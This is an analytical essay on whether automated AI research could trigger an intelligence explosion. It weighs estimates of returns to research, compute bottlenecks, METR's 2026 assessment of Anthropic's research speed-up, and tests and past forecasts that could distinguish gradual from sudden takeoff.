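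Automation can also change the starting speed, *k*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted on the economics blog Noahpinion, argues that AI research resembles the mathematics that AI now excels at. He adds that AI already works at about ten times human speed and doesn't stop at night, so an automated researcher would do roughly fifty times as much each week as a person.

An *r* below 1 rules out endless acceleration but still allows a very large burst at the start. If full automation made research effort accumulate fifty times as fast, a first doubling that would have taken a year would take about a week. Even with *r* at 0.8, ten doublings would take less than five months, and capability would rise 256-fold. People living through this would probably call it an explosion, even though progress would be slowing down throughout.

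### Measuring the returns to research

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the work. If capability and effort have both grown steadily, *r* is the number of times capability has doubled divided by the number of times effort has doubled over the same period. The hard part is deciding what counts as effort.

The value of *r* for chip design depends heavily on how research input is measured. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that keeping chip density doubling every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of researchers therefore doubled about four times while density doubled some 22 times, which puts *r* at around 5. Wallace instead counted computing power as the input, which in his account doubles along with the power of the chips, so *r* is 1.

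Chips had an *r* of 5, far above the threshold, but their improvement didn't run away, which fits JGWeissman's view that the engineers were the bottleneck. A high *r* doesn't cause runaway improvement while people supply nearly all the effort.

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects the published estimates for AI software. Tom Davidson of Forethought produced two of them, one with Daniel Eth and one with Thomas Houlden. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied chess programs, and Ho later studied computer vision and language models with Parker Whitfill.

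| Researchers | Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Growth of software compared with growth of inputs | – | 1–4 |

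Most of the central estimates are above 1, and the highest is for language models, the most relevant field. Only chess, one of Wallace's favourite examples, is below 1. But the ranges are so wide that we can predict little from them. At 0.4, each doubling of effort would take about 50% longer than the one before, while at 4 it would take an eighth as long. Measurements near the threshold are also hard to extrapolate. Ord points out that returns above 1 over a limited period are evidence for an explosion but can't confirm one, because the returns may change later.

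These estimates rest on a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. It includes two kinds of diminishing returns. If twice as many researchers work at the same time, progress speeds up by a factor of only 2^λ, because they partly duplicate each other's work. And each time the technology doubles, its growth rate with a fixed number of researchers falls by a factor of 2^β, because the easy ideas have gone. The returns to research are

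r = λ / β

(Ord also uses the letter *r*, but for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β.)

An explosion can therefore happen even if ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the growth rate that a team of fixed size can achieve falls by 29% every time the technology doubles, but *r* is 1.2. When AI supplies the effort, the number of researchers grows fast enough to make up for the harder problems.

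This limits what we can conclude from the work of the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas (2026). They estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Noahpinion reports that they also found that each unit of progress cost more research money than the last. If a unit is a step on a logarithmic scale, such as an ECI point, this could happen whether *r* is 1.2 or 0.8. Each point would need a constant percentage more effort than the one before, and *r* would affect only the size of that percentage.

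λ may also change. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of getting them to work in parallel. If automation makes the supply of researchers grow extremely fast, this difficulty could matter much more. A λ estimated from companies that hired a few hundred people a year may therefore be too high for a company that can start a million copies of an AI within hours.

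### Two returns instead of one

Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, objects to using a single *r*. The usual model treats many weak researchers as equivalent to one strong one, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

His own model has many research tasks, some of which only people can do. AI can improve by doing its existing tasks with less computing power, or by taking over more of the tasks. He calculates separate returns for efficiency and for automation, and finds that an explosion needs both to be above 1. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only automation does, the same amount of AI labour from a fixed stock of chips is spread over more and more tasks.

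For efficiency, he combined four estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed result has fallen, and got a 2.5-fold improvement a year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year, so the returns come to 1.07. At that value, each doubling takes about 5% less time than the last, and the whole series takes roughly 21 times as long as the first doubling.

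The returns to automation are harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its METR time horizon and estimates how research work divides between short and long tasks. By his estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. He gets returns of 3.45 when he counts only the part of the horizon's growth that comes from better software.

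That number is fragile because the 60% depends on only 15 of the tasks he used, those that took people more than four hours. Including all tasks over an hour would lower the returns to about 1.4. Assuming that no task could make up for a shortage of another would lower them by about as much, and the two changes together would lower them to roughly 0.5. A 50% chance of success on well-defined tasks is also a generous standard for calling a piece of research automated.

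To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the published ranges. A software-driven explosion occurred in 49% of them. In 37%, there was no explosion because efficiency alone improved too slowly; in 7%, because automation alone did; and in the remaining 7%, because both did. He says 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose.

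The simulations are more useful for identifying which measurement matters most. None of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten or more. Until somebody measures it better in the most advanced models, more elaborate theories are unlikely to settle much.

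Tadepalli's model never reaches full automation, and it counts superhuman judgement about what to research as just another gain in efficiency, so an explosion driven by such judgement would not appear in his results. The model also leaves out researchers' need for chips to run experiments, a constraint that could make an explosion much less likely.

### Computing power for experiments

A researcher with a new idea for improving AI usually has to test it by training a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, while the rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If its stock of chips is fixed, a company with a million automated researchers could still be limited to the number of experiments that a thousand people used to run.

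How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which also limits output in an almost fully automated economy. If the elasticity is zero, research needs researchers and chips in fixed proportions. If it is above 1, plentiful researchers can make up for scarce chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from changes in the relative cost of researchers and computing power. When they counted all research computing as the input, they got 2.58, which would easily allow an explosion. When they counted experiments at the scale of the largest models, they got −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is within the margin of error of zero. If the elasticity is about zero, an explosion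 would need more chips from the start.

Values between these extremes also lead to very different outcomes. Suppose that chips account for two-thirds of research spending and that AI provides an unlimited number of free researchers. If the elasticity is 0.5, research can speed up by a factor of at most 1.5. At 0.8 the limit is about 5, at 0.9 it is about 38, and from 1 upwards there is no limit. This is the most convincing form of Wallace's bottleneck argument, but nobody knows the elasticity well enough to say which limit applies, if any.

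Estimates of *r* also depend on whether research effort includes computing power. Tadepalli got his efficiency returns of 1.07 by counting only staff. He also gives a higher growth rate for effort that includes the chips used for experiments. With that rate, the returns fall to 0.8 and growth slows down instead of speeding up, with each doubling taking 15% longer than the last rather than 5% less time.

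Past improvements in efficiency may have depended on having more chips. In a study that Tadepalli uses, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of model with and without certain innovations. The researchers accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of model size. With that factor alone, *r* would be about 0.1. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for the future, because today's models are already large enough to benefit from new ideas that work best at scale. But the study is a good reason to doubt that software would keep improving at its recent pace if companies stopped adding chips.

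Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Better AI brings in more money, which pays for more chips, which make AI better still. In their model, several feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration can do so together. For example, if the research loop had a strength of 0.7 and the loop through chip purchases added 0.4, the total of 1.1 would be enough.

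The loop through chip purchases has a much longer generation time because it requires building factories and power stations. It could sustain an acceleration over several years, but it couldn't do much within a month for a laboratory whose AI researchers had run out of chips.

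## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

In autumn 2026 METR went into Anthropic to find out whether AI was already speeding up the company's research. Its assessment, published on 5 November, is the most direct evidence that anyone outside an AI company has gathered. A shortage of chips doesn't seem to be slowing Anthropic down yet. METR looked for limits on computing power, data and new methods, and found none likely to prevent further progress over the next twelve months. It wasn't confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in, according to the passages that Zvi quotes.

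### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. They went through records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that they did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves.

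Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them.

The published evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The reference page *Epoch AI* explains that Anthropic took Epoch AI's software and added its own tests. AECI covers around 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. Few results connect the public and internal data, so scores on the two indexes aren't directly comparable. The mix of tests also varies. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, by abstatisticalconsulting, points out that Anthropic used 25 evaluations for earlier launches but only 11 for Claude Opus 4.8, and that all the scores on its chart shifted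 slightly.

According to The Indian Express, METR could also use scores in its estimate for three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October 2026 but had not released. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR estimated 1.9 times and said its figure was higher because it included newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

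METR's margin of error for the 1.9 is too narrow. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of the tests is distributed. Other assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and the low end would leave hardly any speed-up to explain. METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

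Toby Ord raised another doubt, reported in 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement). He argues that Claude Mythos Preview came from a much bigger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump. If the trend line allows for that jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Anthropic's spring figures give his argument some support. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the company's old trend, or about five months of progress, but the less capable Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only one point above it.

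Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were just the only part of the analysis Anthropic hadn't removed. He may be right, but outsiders can't evaluate the evidence that was removed. Karthik Tadepalli gave a more useful response, using public data to check whether Anthropic's gains came mostly from catching up with its competitors. According to 80,000 Hours, he had expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it.

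All of this concerns tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned messier work may not have sped up as much. The index can also understate progress. METR pointed out that mathematics scores hadn't started rising much faster, even though AI had begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

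### Finding the cause

Anthropic's computing power had been growing for years, so its usual growth was already part of the old trend. Only faster growth could have made the trend steeper. After seeing the company's figures for training compute, METR was confident that this wasn't the cause. Ord's objection may still hold. A company whose computing power grows steadily can use it for several medium-sized training runs one year and a very large one the next, and its best score will then jump when the large run finishes.

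METR also considered hiring, new data and research breakthroughs. According to 80,000 Hours, any of these might have started the speed-up in late 2025, but none could explain why it lasted. The timing suggests AI, since the change began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

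METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace had doubled, that would put the pace without AI at about 1.2 times the old rate. The 80% is a subjective judgement, and METR was very uncertain about it.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, worked out how much faster the researchers themselves would have to be to double the overall pace of progress. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more computing power. Suppose that each used to contribute half. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast, because 1.5 + 0.5 is twice 0.5 + 0.5.

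To find better methods, researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so that tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she estimates four to nine times as much. She then raises this to perhaps ten times, because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas.

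Her figure is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers.

Cotra's calculation also bears on the dispute about experiments. Her assumption about labour and experiments amounts to an elasticity of substitution of 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, with chips taking two-thirds of research spending, even unlimited labour could speed up research by only 1.5 times, so AI assistance could never have tripled the rate of discovery. Either METR has overestimated AI's effect or extra thinking can replace experiments more easily than the pessimistic estimates imply. (A third possibility is that Anthropic's computing power for experiments grew unusually fast.)

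### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. The public version omits most of the key evidence, including the reasons for attributing the speed-up mainly to AI. METR was free to disclose where the removals affected its findings, and it admitted that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

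Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to speed up their own work. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

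His reason is plausible, because competitors would benefit from knowing exactly what sped up the research. Withholding the details also prevents researchers at other AI companies, who are best placed to find a mistake, from looking for one.

The exact size of the speed-up matters to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold for when the pace of progress doubles. According to Cotra, the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was still less than twofold. In a private version of the same document, it added that the speed-up might plausibly have exceeded that level. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator stood at 1.97.

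The margins of error are too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's view that the models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, the company stated in a later filing that it had done so.

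### A faster pace or a loop

Anthropic could have doubled its pace once and stayed there, or the pace could be rising continually because each model helps build a better one. METR's main estimate compares a single rate before October 2025 with a single rate afterwards, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

But even keeping progress steady at the faster pace requires more and more help from AI. Suppose a laboratory used to keep progress steady by doubling its research labour every year, because ideas kept getting harder to find. At twice the pace, it uses up easy ideas twice as fast, so its labour has to quadruple every year. If hiring still supplies one doubling, AI has to supply the other. A tool that made everybody faster once and then stopped improving would speed up progress only temporarily, because the problems would keep getting harder. If AI caused most of a speed-up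 that has lasted a year, improvements in AI are probably already contributing to some further speed-up in research.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated that progress would keep accelerating only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's models used to gain about 14 points a year on the company's own index, and at 1.9 times that pace they gained about 27 in a year. If AI gave Anthropic's staff no help at the start of that year and really made them 12 times as fast by the end, their productivity would have risen by about 10% per point. Even the very high speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff would therefore leave the feedback below the threshold, though this is a rough check that mixes two indexes, and the 15% is itself a loose estimate.

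Other evidence hints that the pace is still rising. The average answer in the Slack polls was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's published estimates have also gone up. Zvi notes that the company estimated at least 1.5 times in September, before the 1.7 in its document on Haiku 5.5 and the 1.9 that METR reached with the newest models. If Anthropic had switched to a new constant pace, adding newer models should leave the estimate roughly unchanged. But the September figure was only a lower bound, and the private 1.97 from August doesn't fit a steady rise.

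### Experiments with developers

Researchers can measure AI's effect on individual tasks by randomly deciding when people may use it, though they can't run the same company both with and without AI. In early 2025, METR did this for 246 tasks with 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects. The programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

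METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Returning participants needed about 18% less time with AI, while new recruits needed about 4% less. The margins of error for both estimates included no effect.

Selection bias probably made these gains look too small. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the missing tasks were often the ones where they expected AI to help most. Other developers may have refused to take part for the same reason.

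This kind of experiment measures how much AI helps people at one time, so it can't detect a feedback loop. The change between the two rounds is consistent with the tools getting better, but the people and tasks had also changed. The participants were also doing ordinary software work rather than AI research.

The first experiment is more useful as a warning about surveys. The programmers thought they had needed 80% of the usual time but had needed 119%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If respondents at Anthropic overestimated by the same factor, the reported 12 times would fall to 8, which is still a very large gain. But nobody knows whether the error stays the same when people use much stronger AI and answer with an emoji in a chat channel.

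METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) judged that the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey involved too few people and that its questions were too coarse and unhelpfully framed. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a substantial speed-up before AI could do all of the research. That criticism looks well founded after METR's November findings, although the review covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

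### Merged code and work that Claude leads

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much finished code per day into the company's shared software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the amount was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work by themselves for longer. Claude now writes more than 90% of the company's code contributions, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026).

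Anthropic says that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued in July 2026 that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had made individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive. A simple calculation gives a gain of about that size. If code accounts for a third of the value of research and has diminishing returns of the kind economists usually assume, then eight times as much code multiplies output by the cube root of eight, which is two.

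Code production sped up twice, each time after AI became able to do more of the work. A self-reinforcing loop would have this effect, but so would AI that writes longer programs to do the same job. The amount of code also doesn't show whether the next model arrived any sooner as a result of the speedup.

A better measure for this purpose is how much of the research AI can lead. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which could therefore be biased in Claude's favour.

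By Amdahl's law, if 26% of the work took no time, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Most of a doubling in speed would therefore have to come from AI helping with work that people still lead. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. They also saw early signs that work AI does by itself would soon play a larger role.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is the clearest sign of a changing division of labour, but two data points aren't enough to show the shape of the curve. If Claude gains another 25 percentage points every six months, it will lead all of the work by early 2028. If it instead takes on a quarter of the remaining work every six months, people will still lead about 31% then. Zvi quotes a faster extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude is plausibly close to full automation by the end of 2027. Only the slowest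 of these patterns leaves people leading a large share of the work, which would limit the speed-up, as in the earlier example of the factory that always needs some staff.

The measure would be evidence of a self-strengthening loop if new models arrived sooner, or improved more, as Claude's share rose. Anthropic hasn't published enough about its internal models for outsiders to check whether this has happened.

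### Naam's objection

Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that AI still completes only short research tasks without help, and that the rate of progress hasn't kept increasing. METR's findings address one of these objections more fully than the other.

AI can speed up research a lot without leading a project or working on anything for more than an hour. Suppose a researcher spends 60% of the working week on short jobs such as writing code for an experiment or plotting its results. If AI does these jobs almost instantly, the researcher gets through the work about 2.5 times as fast. McCandlish thought METR had found something similar. In his words, AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

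But once the short jobs take no time, the researcher in this example can't go any faster until AI can do some of the other 40%. If AI's ability to handle longer research tasks has stalled, as Naam believes, Anthropic's speed-up should level off even as its models get better at the short ones.

His second objection challenges the idea of a loop more directly. The best score on Epoch AI's public index has followed a nearly straight line since late 2024, with no clear second bend. If a feedback loop were already strong across the whole industry, the line should have bent upwards. The slow gains that Naam found inside OpenAI are also evidence against a strong loop. OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher, according to The Indian Express, but its target date for building one is March 2028.

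Anthropic may be an exception, at least for now. Much of the evidence that its progress has sped up comes from its three newest models, which don't appear in any public index. Naam wrote before METR had published scores for them. The public trend could therefore stay straight for months after research inside one laboratory had begun to accelerate. It could also stay straight because Anthropic only caught up with its competitors, in which case Naam's objection would still hold for the industry as a whole.

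## Observations that would tell the two views apart

In 2010 Wallace asked Perplexed what it would take to show that nothing like the rise of human beings would happen again. Perplexed asked how the world would look different depending on whether Wallace was right, and added that people who claim there is nothing left to worry about need extraordinary evidence too.

In Wallace's view, steady exponential improvement is the best anyone can get, even when the output of a process is fed back into the process. His examples of such loops were programming tools, chip design and Eurisko, a program from around 1980 that could rewrite its own rules of thumb. If he was wrong, people should be able to break this curve of capability wherever they can create such a loop. "Sustained faster than exponential improvement" in one would refute him.

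Wallace's critics didn't accept chip design as a fair test of the two views. wedrifid wrote that it would become relevant once new chips were inventing new design software and techniques. Wallace replied that he would then cite those chips as another example of the curve, and his critics would ask for chips that invent new ways of inventing techniques. wedrifid joked that they wouldn't have that argument because everyone would be dead soon afterwards.

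Wallace was right to be wary of a test that his critics could keep postponing, but JGWeissman had already said that the postponing stops once no step has to wait for a person. A harder problem, raised by wedrifid's joke, is that the result might come too late to be useful.

Wallace's test also has a weakness, because he applied it to loops with only "some degree" of self-improvement. A partly automated loop can slow down even if a fully automated one would keep speeding up. With returns to research of 1.2 and a fixed staff and stock of chips, each doubling would take 13% less time than the last if machines did all the work. If a 1% rise in capability added only 0.5% to research effort, each doubling would take about 32% longer. So if a partly automated laboratory fails to accelerate, that is very weak evidence for Wallace's view. A long acceleration that extra staff and chips can't explain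 would be strong evidence against it.

### Why the first few doublings settle little

Suppose capability doubles every six months at one laboratory. At another, the first doubling also takes six months, but each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Doublings completed | Steady laboratory | Accelerating laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 18 months | 16 months |
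| 5 | 30 months | 25 months |
| 10 | 60 months | 39 months |
| 20 | 120 months | 53 months |

After three doublings the laboratories are less than two months apart, and one late release could hide the difference. The difference is even harder for real observers to detect, because they have to estimate the doubling time from the same data. A steady doubling time of 5.4 months matches the accelerating laboratory's first three dates to within about 18 days. After ten doublings, a steady doubling time no longer fits. For example, 3.9 months gives the right date for the tenth doubling but misses the fifth by five months.

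By then the accelerating laboratory needs about two months per doubling. Under the simple equation, it would complete infinitely many doublings by month 60, when the steady laboratory finishes its tenth. Some physical limit would prevent this, but anyone who waited for ten doublings before deciding would have used about two-thirds of those 60 months.

Measurement error makes it take longer to tell the two views apart. In spring 2026, METR couldn't use its tasks to reliably distinguish a time horizon of 17 hours from one of 40. With errors that large, these two laboratories could look alike for more than two years. Epoch AI had a similar difficulty comparing growth curves, since several curves that keep accelerating predicted the data nearly as well as two straight lines. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can dramatically change when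 things happen.

People on both sides also expect the early stages to look much the same. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, conducted in August and September 2025. Seventeen described AI gradually moving from helping with programming to doing its own research. Their predictions diverged only after that, and the academics were more sceptical of an intelligence explosion than the researchers at leading companies. Claude's growing share of the research at Anthropic therefore fits what most of them expected, whatever they thought would follow.

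The later stages may be hard to see from outside. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. The sample isn't representative, since 182 people were invited, some because they had written about the subject. But if the half who expected internal use are right, public records could keep showing a steady trend for a while after it had ended inside a company.

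### Five tests

Some observations reveal more than the shape of a single curve.

| What to observe | If many small gains add up | If one breakthrough decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the departure from trend | Months of earlier progress, occasionally a year or two | Many years of earlier progress at once |
| Range of measures affected | Different abilities speed up at different times | Most abilities jump together, including untrained ones |
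| Cause | Many methods, more chips and more people | One idea accounts for most of the gain |
| Removal of the last human step | Research goes slightly faster | Research goes many times faster |
| Rivals | Several catch up within months | The leader stays ahead or pulls further away |

The first test works only if people choose the measure and draw the trend line before the new system appears. They also need a threshold that suits a fast-moving field. AI Impacts looked for jumps worth at least ten years of earlier progress. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has been rising by 14 points a year, that would be 140 points, over three times the total gain since GPT-4. A more sensible threshold would be two years of progress in a single release, or 28 points, which is four times the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

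Mathematics offers a partial case for the second test. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano argued that AI brought more mathematical advances in October 2026 than the previous decade had. He thinks machine learning research could go the same way, because the two fields are alike in many respects and companies are investing heavily in automating AI research. But he says machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power.

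A surge confined to mathematics would fit Garfinkel's view, in which machines overtake people in one field after another. If machine learning, laboratory biology and business management all surged within the same few months, the breakthrough view would look much stronger. The best evidence would come from tasks that developers hadn't trained their systems to do, because gains on those tasks couldn't simply reflect where companies put their effort.

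Researchers can test for a single cause by retraining a system without the new idea and measuring how much of the gain disappears. The result can be misleading because improvements often multiply. If three changes each double a system's efficiency, the total gain is eightfold. Removing any one of them leaves a fourfold gain, so each seems to account for half of the total, and the three shares add up to more than the whole. Counting doublings avoids this problem, because each change accounts for one of the three. Researchers could also run the new method on five-year-old computers. If it still worked well, those computers already had the kind of hardware overhang that Yudkowsky and Byrnes describe.

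A company could test the effect of removing the last human step by giving two research teams the same chips for three months. People would direct the AI systems in one team, and the systems would work alone in the other. A simpler test would reduce the human share of the work in stages. If people are the only bottleneck, cutting their share from 10% to 1% raises the maximum speed-up from 10 times to 100 times. If the speed-up levels off at 15 times, something else has become the slowest step, probably the wait for experiments.

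In a later forum discussion, a reader imagined a program that gained total power within a millisecond, and asked what evidence could show whether its progress had been continuous. Someone suggested looking at how the systems had improved themselves. If some AI systems make a few improvements and then run out of ideas, while others go on improving without help, there is a real threshold between them. The team without people could also show this, if the company let it run long enough to get stuck. The experiment is risky because, if JGWeissman is right, the systems could improve very quickly with nobody directing them.

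Comparing the leading company with its rivals requires measuring how many months a second company takes to match the leader and how large the capability gap is during that time. Theft would complicate the result, because a rival that caught up by stealing would end the leader's advantage even if the original advance had been a breakthrough. Christiano and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, both think China could steal the most powerful systems or the methods for building them.

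### Forecasts already made

Wallace's 2010 forecast that human-level AI wasn't near held up for at least a decade. He didn't say how long "near" was, so nobody can fix a date on which the forecast failed. The forecast also doesn't test his view that AI improves along a steady curve, because human-level AI could arrive early or late whether progress is gradual or comes from a breakthrough.

Yudkowsky's early forecasts gave more detail about speed. In his original account of foom, he used "fast" to mean "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He also argued that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein was tiny on the scale of possible minds, and many readers took this to mean that AI would cross it almost at once. In 2025 he acknowledged that he had underestimated how long this would take.

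Several people in the discussion that followed defended the original idea. Some thought that language models had started near human level because they imitate human writing, so their slow climb since then is little evidence about an AI that learns in another way. Another participant pointed out that the best models could barely reason until late 2024, so if they reached Einstein's level within a couple of years, the claim would have proved largely right. The first defence would be more convincing if somebody had made it before the slow climb began. It also applies the forecast to a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, so present evidence can't count against it.

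The best-known prediction on which Yudkowsky and Christiano differed was whether an AI would perform at gold-medal standard by 2025 in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's strongest school students. In late 2021, Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more, and Christiano put it below 8%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had reached that standard by solving five of the six problems.

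Yudkowsky had considered this result about twice as likely as Christiano had, so it favours him by only about two to one. Someone who had trusted them equally on such questions should now trust Yudkowsky somewhat more. AI improved at mathematics faster than Christiano expected, and he had based his odds partly on extrapolating past progress.

The 2025 gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad doesn't show that there was a jump. Google DeepMind's systems had come within one point of gold in 2024, scoring 28 out of 42, although they took far longer than the contest allows on some problems. The 2025 systems scored 35 within the time limit. Two companies succeeded in the same month, as we would expect if Christiano is right that the field is crowded.

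One reader reviewed part of the 2021 debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky and judged that Christiano looked mildly better overall. Christiano had predicted large revenues and investment before AGI, and a smoother rise in coding ability. The reader thought Christiano had been wrong about the chip maker Nvidia, and complained that Yudkowsky was hard to grade because he had mostly avoided confident predictions.

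Even a spectacular achievement can fit both views. The blogger Scott Alexander described a hard takeoff as an AI going from the intelligence of a cow to proving the Riemann hypothesis within a month. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's mathematicians has claimed a proof of the hypothesis, made with Claude. If the proof holds up, the result will match Alexander's example, but progress will have been less sudden than he described, since AI systems had reached the Olympiad's gold standard 16 months earlier.

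### Forecasts that moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project has tried harder than most to make checkable predictions. Its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, described AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, newer data had raised the figure to about 75%.

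The group's expected dates have moved in both directions. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reports that the group pushed its dates back at the end of December 2025, to 2034 for superintelligence. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved them closer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, changed his estimate of when AI will be able to replace a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

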